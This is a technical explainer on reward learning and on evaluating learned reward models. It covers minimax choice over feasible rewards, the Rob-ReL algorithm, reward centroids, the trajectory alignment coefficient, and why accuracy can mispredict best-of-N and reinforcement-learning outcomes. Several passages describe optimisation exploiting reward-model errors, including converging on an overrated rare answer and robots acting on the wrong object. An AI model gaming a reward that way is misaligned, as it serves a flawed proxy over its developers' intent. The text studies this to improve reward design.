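When we are choosing a reward to deploy, the minimax choice is the Chebyshev centre of the feasible set, the reward whose distance to the farthest candidate is as small as possible. That distance is the set's radius, and it equals the uninformativeness. If we pick a candidate arbitrarily instead, the error can be as large as the set's diameter, which is the largest distance between two candidates. In the driving example, if the distance between two rewards is the difference in predicted speed, the radius is 25 and the diameter is 50.

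The centre can lie outside the feasible set even if the set is convex. For example, the set might consist of the four rewards (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), together with all their weighted averages. If the distance between two rewards is their largest difference on any action, the centre is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is 0.5 from each of the four. Its entries sum to 1.5, but the entries of every reward in the set sum to at least 2, so an algorithm that only considers rewards consistent with the feedback could never return the centre.

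If the distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, the radius is at least half the diameter. This is because the distance between the two candidates that are farthest apart is at most the sum of their distances from the centre, and neither of those is more than the radius. So the minimax choice can at best halve the worst-case error of an arbitrary pick. With the L2 distance, Jung's theorem also limits the radius to 71% of the diameter, so the minimax choice reduces the worst-case error by between 29% and 50%.

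The planning error isn't symmetric and violates the triangle inequality, so the saving can be much larger. Suppose the feasible set contains every reward between 0 and 1 under which the first of three actions is optimal, alone or tied with others. One candidate is (0, 0, 0). An agent that optimises it can lose 1 under A, so the diameter is 1, the maximum. But an agent that optimises A always takes the first action and loses nothing under any candidate, so the radius is 0. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in a run of H steps the radius can be 0 while the diameter is H, and that for the greedy-policy error, which counts only immediate rewards, the radius can be 0 while the diameter is 1.

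The radius can be exactly zero while the diameter is positive only if there are ties, meaning that some candidate has more than one optimal policy. If each candidate has only one optimal policy, and it is the same policy for all of them, then every candidate leads to the same behaviour and an arbitrary pick is just as good. Without ties, the radius can still be much smaller than the diameter, as with A and B.

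### When the target is A or B

Suppose feedback has ruled out every reward function except A and B, and the reward will be used to choose an action. Optimising B could lose 1, as calculated earlier, while always taking the first action loses at most 0.1.

A policy that randomises does slightly better. If the agent takes the first action with probability p and otherwise the second, its expected loss is 1 − p when the target is A and 0.1p when the target is B. Raising p lowers the first loss and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

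1 − p = 0.1p, which gives p = 1/1.1, or about 0.909.

The worst-case loss is then about 0.091. Taking the third action never helps, because it is worth 0 under both rewards.

In their September 2025 preprint, Lazzati and Metelli say that a mixture of the first two actions "with equal probabilities" is better than always taking the first. That is wrong when the gap Δ is small, because an equal mixture loses 0.5 under A. With B = (1 − Δ, 1, 0), the best probability for the first action is 1/(1 + Δ), which is one half only if Δ = 1. They also give the uninformativeness as Δ. This is correct for policies that don't randomise, but with randomisation it is Δ/(1 + Δ).

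Randomising lowers the guaranteed loss by only 0.009, and the guarantee applies to the average loss. If the agent decides only once, it has a 9% chance of taking the second action, which loses 1 under A. Someone who minds a large loss may prefer always taking the first action, which never loses more than 0.1.

Like the earlier coin toss between two actions, this mixture is never the only optimal policy for a reward, so a developer who wants it has to deploy the policy itself.

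### Rob-ReL

Finding the minimax choice is easy with two candidates, but a feasible set usually contains infinitely many. Lazzati and Metelli developed an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for one application, estimating how much better one policy is than another under the target. It accepts three kinds of feedback: demonstrations from someone within a known distance t of optimal, error-free comparisons of trajectories, and error-free comparisons of policies. The feedback may come from several environments, as long as they have the same states, actions and number of steps.

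Each candidate reward implies some gap between the two policies' returns. If m is the smallest of these gaps and M the largest, the best estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and its worst-case error is half the width of the range, (M − m)/2. Rob-ReL finds these numbers as follows:

1. From recorded runs, estimate how often each policy visits each state and takes each action at each step.
2. Explore every environment in which somebody gave a demonstration, and estimate its transition probabilities. These are needed to work out how well an optimal policy would have done there.
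3. Search for the feasible reward with the smallest gap. Start with a reward of zero, and repeatedly adjust it to lower the gap. Whenever the reward breaks one of the feedback's conditions, raise the penalty for breaking that condition.
4. Search for the feasible reward with the largest gap in the same way.
5. Return the midpoint and half the width.

Any local optimum the searches find is also a global one. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so the gap is too, and the conditions from comparisons are linear. The highest return J*(R) is the maximum of many linear functions, so it is convex. The feasible set is therefore convex, and minimising or maximising a linear function over a convex set is a standard problem.

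The two endpoints also give the worst-case error of any other estimate x, which is the larger of x − m and M − x. One can use this to check another algorithm's output.

The theoretical guarantee requires that some reward meets every condition with room to spare, by a margin ξ. This rules out demonstrators who are exactly optimal, because no policy can do better than optimal and there is never any room. A user who believes that the demonstrator is optimal has to set t above zero anyway. Under this assumption, Lazzati and Metelli prove that both outputs are within ε of the correct values with probability 1 − δ. The number of recorded runs needed for each policy is at most about

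SAH⁵ log(1/δ) / (ε²ξ²),

where S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps. Learning the transition probabilities can take up to about S times as many runs. The number of search iterations is also polynomial in all these quantities.

The bound on how much data is needed is very loose. For 3 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, with ε and ξ both 0.1, it comes to about 280 million runs, even without the logarithm and the constants. In simulations of that size for the conference version, Lazzati and Metelli used 50 recorded runs and 100 exploration runs, and the average errors were 0.07 for the midpoint and 0.09 for half the width. Ten times as much data reduced both to 0.02. In a larger problem with 100 states, 10 actions and 15 steps, more data reduced the midpoint error from 0.13 to 0.04 and the half-width error from 0.33 to 0.06.

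### Alice's preference for going right

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate Rob-ReL with the three-lane road. Under Alice's reward, always going right is better than always going left by 0.39. The algorithm has to estimate this gap from six randomly generated pieces of feedback: one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons. They give it the exact policies and transition probabilities, so this simulation tests only the search.

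After 1,200 iterations, the smallest gap was −0.62 and the largest was 1.02. Rob-ReL returned 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. The actual error was 0.19. An arbitrary candidate could be off by as much as 1.64, because it could have the largest gap while the target has the smallest. But with Alice's actual reward as the target, the worst candidate would have been off by 1.01.

The range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback weren't enough to show which policy is better. Guessing zero without running any algorithm would have had a worst-case error of 1.02, not much more than the algorithm's 0.82. The algorithm is still useful because it shows that the feedback is weak, which an ordinary learned reward wouldn't reveal.

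Someone who has to choose between the two policies can use the same range. Always going right loses at most 0.62, and always going left loses at most 1.02. Choosing right with probability 0.62 and left otherwise lowers the worst-case expected loss to about 0.39.

### Averaging over the candidates

A minimax choice ignores how plausible each candidate reward is. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe worst-case methods, including their own, as potentially "overly conservative". The alternative is to give each reward a weight and minimise the average loss. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, does this using probabilities as the weights. It starts with a prior over rewards and updates it according to how well each reward explains the demonstrations.

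A policy's return is linear in the reward, so its average return over all candidates is its return under their mean. The policy with the highest average return can therefore be found by planning for that single mean reward. If A and B are equally likely, their mean is (0.95, 0.5, 0) and the agent always takes the first action. Its average loss is 0.05, compared with 0.091 for the minimax mixture, and its worst-case loss is 0.1. The agent would take the second action only if B had a probability above 91%.

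Minimax planning is much harder because finding the candidate reward that is worst for a policy requires maximising a convex function, which is computationally hard in general. Rob-ReL avoids this only because the difference in return between two fixed policies is linear in the reward.

The difficulty with averaging is choosing the weights. Lazzati and Metelli prove that weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally, as Ramachandran and Amir proposed, can favour some policies over others before anyone has seen a demonstration. For example, suppose an agent can finish at once, or enter a hall and then leave by either of two exits. With γ = 0.9 and every reward drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, entering the hall is optimal 62% of the time, because the agent can use the better of the two exits.

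Their own prior is uniform over a different set. It limits how good or bad each state can be and how far each action can fall short of the best, instead of limiting the rewards themselves. In the environment where the demonstrations took place, every deterministic policy is then equally likely to be optimal, so entering the hall gets 50%. The average of the feasible rewards in this set, which they call the reward centroid, has a simple formula for each of three models of the demonstrator:

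- If the demonstrator is optimal, the reward is 1 for the action they take in each state they visit and 0 for the other actions there.
- If they follow the maximum causal entropy model, it is ln π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that they take action a in state s.
- If they are Boltzmann-rational, it is the logarithm of π(a|s) divided by the probability of their most likely action in that state.

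These formulas leave out scale and added constants. They use only the demonstrator's policy and the states it visits, so estimating them requires no simulator or model of the environment. An agent that optimises the centroid in the original environment is also optimal under the target if the model of the demonstrator is right.

For an optimal demonstrator who visits twelve states, each in at least 10% of runs, about 55 runs are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95% confidence. The other two formulas require probabilities, which are harder to estimate. In an environment with twelve states and three actions, where every action has a probability of at least 10%, the bound for the maximum causal entropy model is about 10 million runs for an error of 0.1. As with Rob-ReL, far fewer runs may be enough in practice.

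In a different environment, the centroid rewards an agent for repeating the demonstrator's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tried it on a 10×10 grid where the demonstrator goes right for a few squares and then stops. In the new environment, every arrow action moves the agent in the opposite direction. The agent earns 1 for pressing "right" wherever the demonstrator did, although this now takes it left. The resulting policy was similar to one designed to match, as closely as possible, how often the demonstrator had been in each square and taken each action there. If the demonstrator only wanted to get to the last square, the centroid rewards the wrong thing everywhere except in that square, where staying put earns 1 per step.

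The comparison was between two policies, so it shows what the method does but doesn't measure how much target reward it loses. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that Fu, Luo and Levine had already found that the second formula can cause errors in new environments. They also don't claim that their weights describe anyone's beliefs about the target. The weights depend on the environment, and treating all policies as equally likely makes walking into a wall forever as plausible an aim as reaching a goal. An average loss with these weights therefore isn't a forecast of the actual loss. Someone who knows which rewards are plausible would do better with a prior based on that knowledge than with either uniform prior.

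### How pessimistic to be

One unlikely candidate can change the minimax choice substantially. If the feasible set contains C = (0, 1, 0) as well as A and B, the best probability for the first action falls from 91% to 50%, and the worst-case loss rises from 0.091 to 0.5. The minimax calculation doesn't use the candidates' probabilities, so the result is the same even if C is a thousand times less likely than the others. An agent that averaged over the candidates, with a 1% weight on C, would still take the first action every time.

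Scale can have the same effect. If the candidates are A and 10B = (9, 10, 0), taking the first action loses 1 under the second candidate instead of 0.1, so the agent should again take each action half the time. But B and 10B rank all policies identically, and no one can tell them apart from feedback such as optimal demonstrations. With no limit on the size of rewards, the worst-case planning loss can be infinite for every policy. Lazzati and Metelli limit rewards to between 0 and 1, but the answer then depends partly on that limit. Dividing each loss by the candidate's range would remove the effect of scale, but a trivial loss could then count as total when that range is small.

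The result also depends on whether the worst case is defined by regret or by return. Lazzati and Metelli's planning loss is regret, but an agent could instead maximise its lowest return. Suppose there are two actions and the target reward is either (1, 0) or (0, 0.1). To minimise the largest regret, the agent takes the first action 91% of the time. To maximise the lowest return, it takes the second action 91% of the time, because the second candidate's rewards are so small that it gives the lower return under most policies. If the target is (1, 0), the agent that maximises its lowest return loses 0.91 of a possible return of 1, while the regret-minimising agent loses only 0.09.

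*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes training language models to minimise worst-case regret, whereas standard robust optimisation maximises worst-case value.

### If the target isn't in the feasible set

All these guarantees assume that the target is one of the candidates. Suppose a demonstrator always takes the first of three actions. The minimax policy takes that action too, whether we assume that the demonstrator is optimal or only within 0.1 of optimal. The uninformativeness is 0 if we assume optimality and 0.1 if we assume near-optimality, so the stronger assumption lowers the bound on the agent's loss without changing what the agent does. If the target is B, the agent loses 0.1 under either assumption. If the target is C and the demonstrator takes the first action out of habit, the agent loses 1.

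Errors in comparisons can make weak feedback look perfect. Suppose a tired person says that the first action is at least as good as the second, the second at least as good as the third, and the third at least as good as the first. Only rewards that are equal for all three actions meet these conditions, so the gap between any two actions is 0, and the uninformativeness for estimating that gap is also 0. Rob-ReL's guarantee doesn't apply here, since no reward meets the conditions strictly. But one wrong answer can also exclude the target reward without causing a contradiction, and then there is no visible sign of the error.

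A more cautious approach is to build the set of possible rewards so that it allows for errors. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, do this for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without first learning a separate reward. They construct the set from the data and show that it contains the true reward with high probability. They also show that fine-tuning an ordinary model of this kind, without retraining it, is enough to get the robust policy. Allowing for uncertainty in the data doesn't by itself correct a wrong assumption about how people make choices, and Skalse and Abate argue that all the standard assumptions are too simple. Enlarging the set makes it more likely to contain the target reward, but the worst-case loss either stays the same or grows.

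### A separate answer for each use

The same feasible set can be very informative for one application and nearly useless for another. The table shows the minimax choices when only A and B remain.

| Application | Minimax choice | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with all three actions | First action 91% of the time, otherwise the second | 0.09 |
| Planning without the first action | Second action | 0 |
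| Estimating how much better the first action is than the second | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Estimating how much better the first action is than the third | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Estimating how much better the second action is than the third | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learning the reward, with the L2 distance | (0.95, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 |

The feedback determines what to do when the first action is unavailable, but it leaves the difference in reward between the first two actions very uncertain. The EPIC and STARC distances between A and B don't show this.

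Separate answers may be inconsistent with each other. The three estimated gaps in the table are consistent, because 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95. But if (0, 0, 0) is also a candidate, the estimate for the first action over the third falls to 0.5, while the other two stay at 0.45 and 0.5. No reward has these three gaps. Someone who uses the answers together, for example to work out one gap from the other two, could reach a conclusion that no candidate supports.

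Uninformativeness can also help us choose what to ask next. Lazzati and Metelli suggest asking for the feedback that reduces it the most in the worst case, when the reply is the least helpful one possible. Suppose the candidates are A, B and C and the application is planning, so the uninformativeness is 0.5. If we ask an error-free person to compare the second and third actions, they may say that the second is at least as good, which is true under all three candidates and rules out none of them. Comparing the first and third may also rule out none. But if we ask about the first and second, one reply leaves only A, and the other leaves B and C, under both of which the second action is best. Either reply reduces the uninformativeness to 0. B and C are still 0.46 apart by EPIC and by the minimal version of STARC, but we don't need to know which of them is the target to choose among these three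 actions.

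## Judging learned reward models by agreement or by results

Developers rarely compute a minimax choice over every reward that fits their data. They usually train one reward model and score it by how well it agrees with people's preferences or by the results of using it. An agreement score is like a general-purpose distance, because the reward model gets the same score however it will be used. A score based on results is closer to an application error.

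### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose an agreement score that requires a person's preferences between trajectories but no target reward. For each pair that the person has compared, one checks which trajectory has the higher return under the reward function. The trajectory alignment coefficient is then

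(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y those that tie only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In their example, a reward function for a car gives a safe trip 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option, a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash, averages 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

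For A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0.9, 1, 0), the coefficient is 0. Both rank the first action above the third, but they disagree about the order of the first and second, and the second and third tie only under A.

Positive scaling doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does potential shaping if the two trajectories in each pair have the same starting state or the same distribution of starting states. But the coefficient doesn't measure how much better one option is than another. B has a coefficient of 0.33 with both (1, 0.99, 0) and (1, 0.01, 0), although an agent that optimises B loses 0.01 under the first and 0.99 under the second.

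Muslimani and colleagues suggest that the coefficient can also serve as a distance metric between two rewards. Subtracting it from 1 breaks the triangle inequality, so the result isn't even a pseudometric. For example, the distance would be 0.18 from A to (1, 0.5, 0) and 0.67 from there to B, but 1 from A to B, which is more than the sum of the other two. Taking √((1 − coefficient)/2), as EPIC does with the Pearson correlation, gives a pseudometric for any fixed set of pairs, as long as no reward ties on all of them.

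Two small studies suggest that the coefficient helps people design rewards. In the first, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for a simple grid task. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the second study, in which 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time for the six people who saw the coefficient and 20% for the five who didn't. The standard errors were large, at 18 and 20 percentage points, because the groups were so small.

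*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the coefficient reliably predicted which trained agents would be preferred only when there were more than a certain number of comparisons. The paper's main experiments collected at most 40, probably too few for the coefficient to help much.

### Ranking trajectories instead of training policies

The September 2026 paper *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* uses the coefficient to compare learned rewards with a known true reward. It gives three reasons for doing this instead of evaluating trained policies. Training policies takes more resources. Evaluating a trained policy also tests only the behaviour that the learned reward ranks highest, while the coefficient measures how the reward ranks all the trajectories in a set. Finally, the paper aims to produce rewards that match the true one, "rather than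 reward functions that can train policies".

Its method learns a reward from preferences between imagined trajectories, without running anything in the environment. In a simulated insulin task, a language model judged the trajectories using a realistic description of the goals, and the learned reward had a coefficient of 0.85. When a language model wrote the reward directly from the same description, the coefficient was 0.27.

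This is good evidence that the method ranks trajectories better, but weaker evidence that an agent trained on the reward would do better. Suppose a learned reward ranks 500 trajectories correctly, except that it puts the worst one at the top. Only 499 of the 124,750 pairs are in the wrong order, so the coefficient is 0.992, but an agent that optimises this reward aims for the worst trajectory. The paper's 500 test trajectories came from policies at various stages of training on the true reward, so they may not include what an agent trained on the learned reward would do.

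### Accuracy and two uses of a reward model

For language models, the usual agreement score is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher reward. If there are no ties, the trajectory alignment coefficient is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the two contain the same information.

One use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. The language model itself doesn't change. The other use is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model to maximise

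average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model.

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and λ sets its strength.

A small example shows how much the use of a reward model can matter. Suppose a chatbot has three possible answers with target rewards (1, 0, 0). It gives each of the first two 49.5% of the time and the third 1%. The reward model assigns them (1, 0, 1.1), so its only mistake is to overrate the rare third answer. The reward model's accuracy is 98% on pairs of answers drawn from the chatbot, excluding pairs that tie under the target.

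| Use of the reward model | Average target reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Best of 16 | 0.85 |
| Best of 100 | 0.37 |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 0 |

The reinforcement learning rows assume that training reaches the optimum. The third answer appears among 16 samples 15% of the time and among 100 samples 63% of the time, and the reward model picks it whenever it appears. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns more generally that a larger N in best-of-N makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

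### When a low training error limits regret

If the reward model is trained on the chatbot's own answers, its average error on them is only 0.01 × 1.1 = 0.011, but an agent that fully optimises the learned reward still loses all of the true reward.

An average error below 0.01 would have guaranteed that the agent takes the first answer. For the third answer to look at least as good as the first, the errors in their two rewards must add up to at least 1. This raises the average error least when the whole error is on the third answer, which makes up 1% of the data, and even then the average rises by 0.01. If the third answer made up only a millionth of the data, the average error would have to be below a millionth to give the same guarantee. If the data never contained the third answer, even a training error of zero would not guarantee that the agent takes the first.

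*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) expresses this dependence with a coverage coefficient C, which measures how far a policy's answers depart from the training data. To compute it, divide the probability of each answer under the policy by its share of the data, square the result, and average over the data. The reward model then misjudges the policy's average reward by at most

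√(C × mean squared error on the training data).

In the example, the mean squared error is 0.0121. For a policy that always gives the first answer, C is about 2, so the reward model's error about that policy is at most 0.16. For a policy that always gives the third answer, C is 100 and the error is at most 1.1, which is also its actual error.

Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as before, so C is at most N if the training data came from the same language model. Reinforcement learning without a penalty has no such limit. This is one reason to expect accuracy to predict the results of best-of-N better than those of reinforcement learning.

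Collecting more labels doesn't necessarily fix poor coverage. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds regret by the reward's error and a coverage factor. It focuses on the coverage factor because the error shrinks with more labels, while the factor can be arbitrarily large.

Another remedy is to change how the agent uses the reward. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares a greedy policy, which takes the answer with the highest estimated reward, with a pessimistic one, which allows for error in that estimate. The greedy policy's guarantee depends on how well the data cover every policy it might choose, while the pessimistic policy's guarantee depends only on coverage of the best policy. However, the pessimistic policy requires an upper bound on the reward model's error in advance, and a safe bound may be too loose to be useful.

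### The same reward models in both uses

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested both uses directly. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

In a best-of-N test, each of 113 reward models selected from 16 answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Across seven sets of tasks, the correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87.

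For reinforcement learning, they trained the same language model with 17 of the reward models, using PPO, a standard algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. The table shows four of the reward models. The last two columns average over different tasks, so their scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Best of 16 | After PPO |
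|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu 8B RL | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built on Tulu 8B SFT | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu 8B SFT, deliberately trained badly | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The Llama reward model was the best of the 17 for choosing answers but hardly improved the language model when used for training. The third reward model in the table was much worse at choosing answers but much better for training, so no single score can rank the two correctly for both uses.

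Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to mismatched reward models. Five of the 17 either came from a different model family than the language model or had learned only from a different set of prompts, and all five did worse in PPO than the nine well-matched ones. Among those nine, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but results after PPO ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7. The researchers advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

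The correlations in this experiment depend heavily on which reward models are included. Across all 17, the published benchmark scores correlate with results at 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.72 for PPO. Without the three models that Malik and colleagues deliberately trained badly, the correlations fall to 0.66 and −0.72. The benchmark is good at identifying a useless reward model, but among decent ones, higher scores went with worse results from PPO. That negative correlation comes mostly from the five mismatched reward models, all tested on one language model, so its size may not be the same in other cases.

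For each reward model, Malik and colleagues also reported the best PPO checkpoint across several training settings. This is reasonable if a developer can check the results and stop training in time, but it hides any later collapse.

Malik and colleagues found that four other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N performance well and PPO performance poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with training results.

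### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still work poorly for training a language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to low reward variance, which means that the rewards differ little across the answers the language model currently gives.

In the simplest model of training, each answer has a score s, and its probability p is proportional to eˢ. Without a KL penalty, policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes PPO, changes each score at the rate

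p × (the answer's reward − the current average reward).

If all the likely answers have nearly the same reward, every score changes very slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward's variance to the power −⅓. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower limit on training time tenfold.

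Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, so it doesn't measure their variance. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally likely answers. One reward model ranks them all correctly but gives them almost identical rewards. Another gives the best answer a much higher reward than the rest but ranks the other 999 backwards, so its accuracy is 0.2%. In best-of-16 sampling, the first always picks the best of the 16, while the second picks the worst of them 98% of the time. In reinforcement learning, however, training with the second can move the language model to the best answer quickly, while training with the first can take arbitrarily long.

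Which reward model is better for training can also depend on the language model. Suppose two reward models each give a high reward to only one answer, and the two answers are different but both good. A language model that almost never gives the first answer will learn very slowly from the first reward model but may learn quickly from the second. Another language model may learn faster from the first.

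Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with another reward model standing in for the target reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by compressing the target's rewards without changing their order. After one round of training, they measured how much the target reward had increased.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the increase |
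|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

These correlations are over six reward models, and they are strongly affected by the compressed one, which had perfect accuracy and the lowest variance by design. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the language model's own answers rank the reward models in exactly the same order, so we can't tell from those five alone which property mattered. The experiment confirms that a language model can improve slowly when trained with a perfectly accurate reward model, but it is weaker evidence of how often that happens with ordinary reward models.

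At first, training on some of the learned rewards worked better than training on the target reward, because the learned rewards had higher variance. With longer training, the target reward levelled off sooner when training used a learned reward, and it could start to fall.

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models. The reward model that increased target reward the most differed from one language model to another, as the theory predicts.

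### Errors that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong reward can speed up training even when the right one is available. Suppose the target rewards of three answers are 1, 0.8 and −1, and the language model gives them 1%, 30% and 69% of the time. By the formula above, the score of the second, mediocre answer rises 26 times as fast as that of the best one. The model can then keep giving mostly the mediocre answer for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, its score falls and the best answer's score rises.

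With these three answers, the wrong reward is 0.46 from the target under the minimal version of STARC. The planning error is zero because both rewards have the same best answer. A reader can't tell from either number that the wrong reward trains faster. Shang and colleagues make this objection to EPIC, DARD and STARC, which don't account for how an error affects policy gradient.

An error can also be harmless because the answer it affects is rare. In the earlier example with rewards (1, 0, 1.1), the first answer's score initially rises 41 times as fast as the overrated third answer's. A short training run would therefore mostly learn the first answer, although full optimisation without a penalty would end at the third.

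"Training by reinforcement learning" is too vague to define an application, because the result depends on the starting model, the algorithm and when training stops. Lazzati and Metelli's loss can account for all three, but only after someone has trained the policy.

Shang and colleagues tried to avoid that problem by adjusting accuracy. Their score ignores a mistake if every rejected answer has a lower reward than the language model's current average, since training is unlikely to favour such answers. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The adjusted score usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

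### Testing on the model's own answers

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which used language models as judges to provide the reward, also found that agreement and results can diverge. With judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the policy trained with a specially trained judge peaked at a rating of 803. By step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge. The specially trained judge was still the better choice for somebody who stopped at the peak.

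Accuracy can also fail to predict best-of-N results. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) retrained a reward model on checked outputs from the model it would be used with. The retrained reward model was better at choosing image captions but had lower benchmark accuracy. The paper recommends testing how well a reward model picks the best sample from the model it will be used with. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models separately by their results in best-of-N and in PPO.

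Results can also mislead if the measure of success is too coarse. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robots trained with rewards computed from images and found that neither a reward model's overall accuracy nor the robot's success rate shows whether the robot has learned to act on the wrong object. It recommends testing how the reward model scores that mistake before training, then checking outcomes during training with a measurement that doesn't use the reward model.
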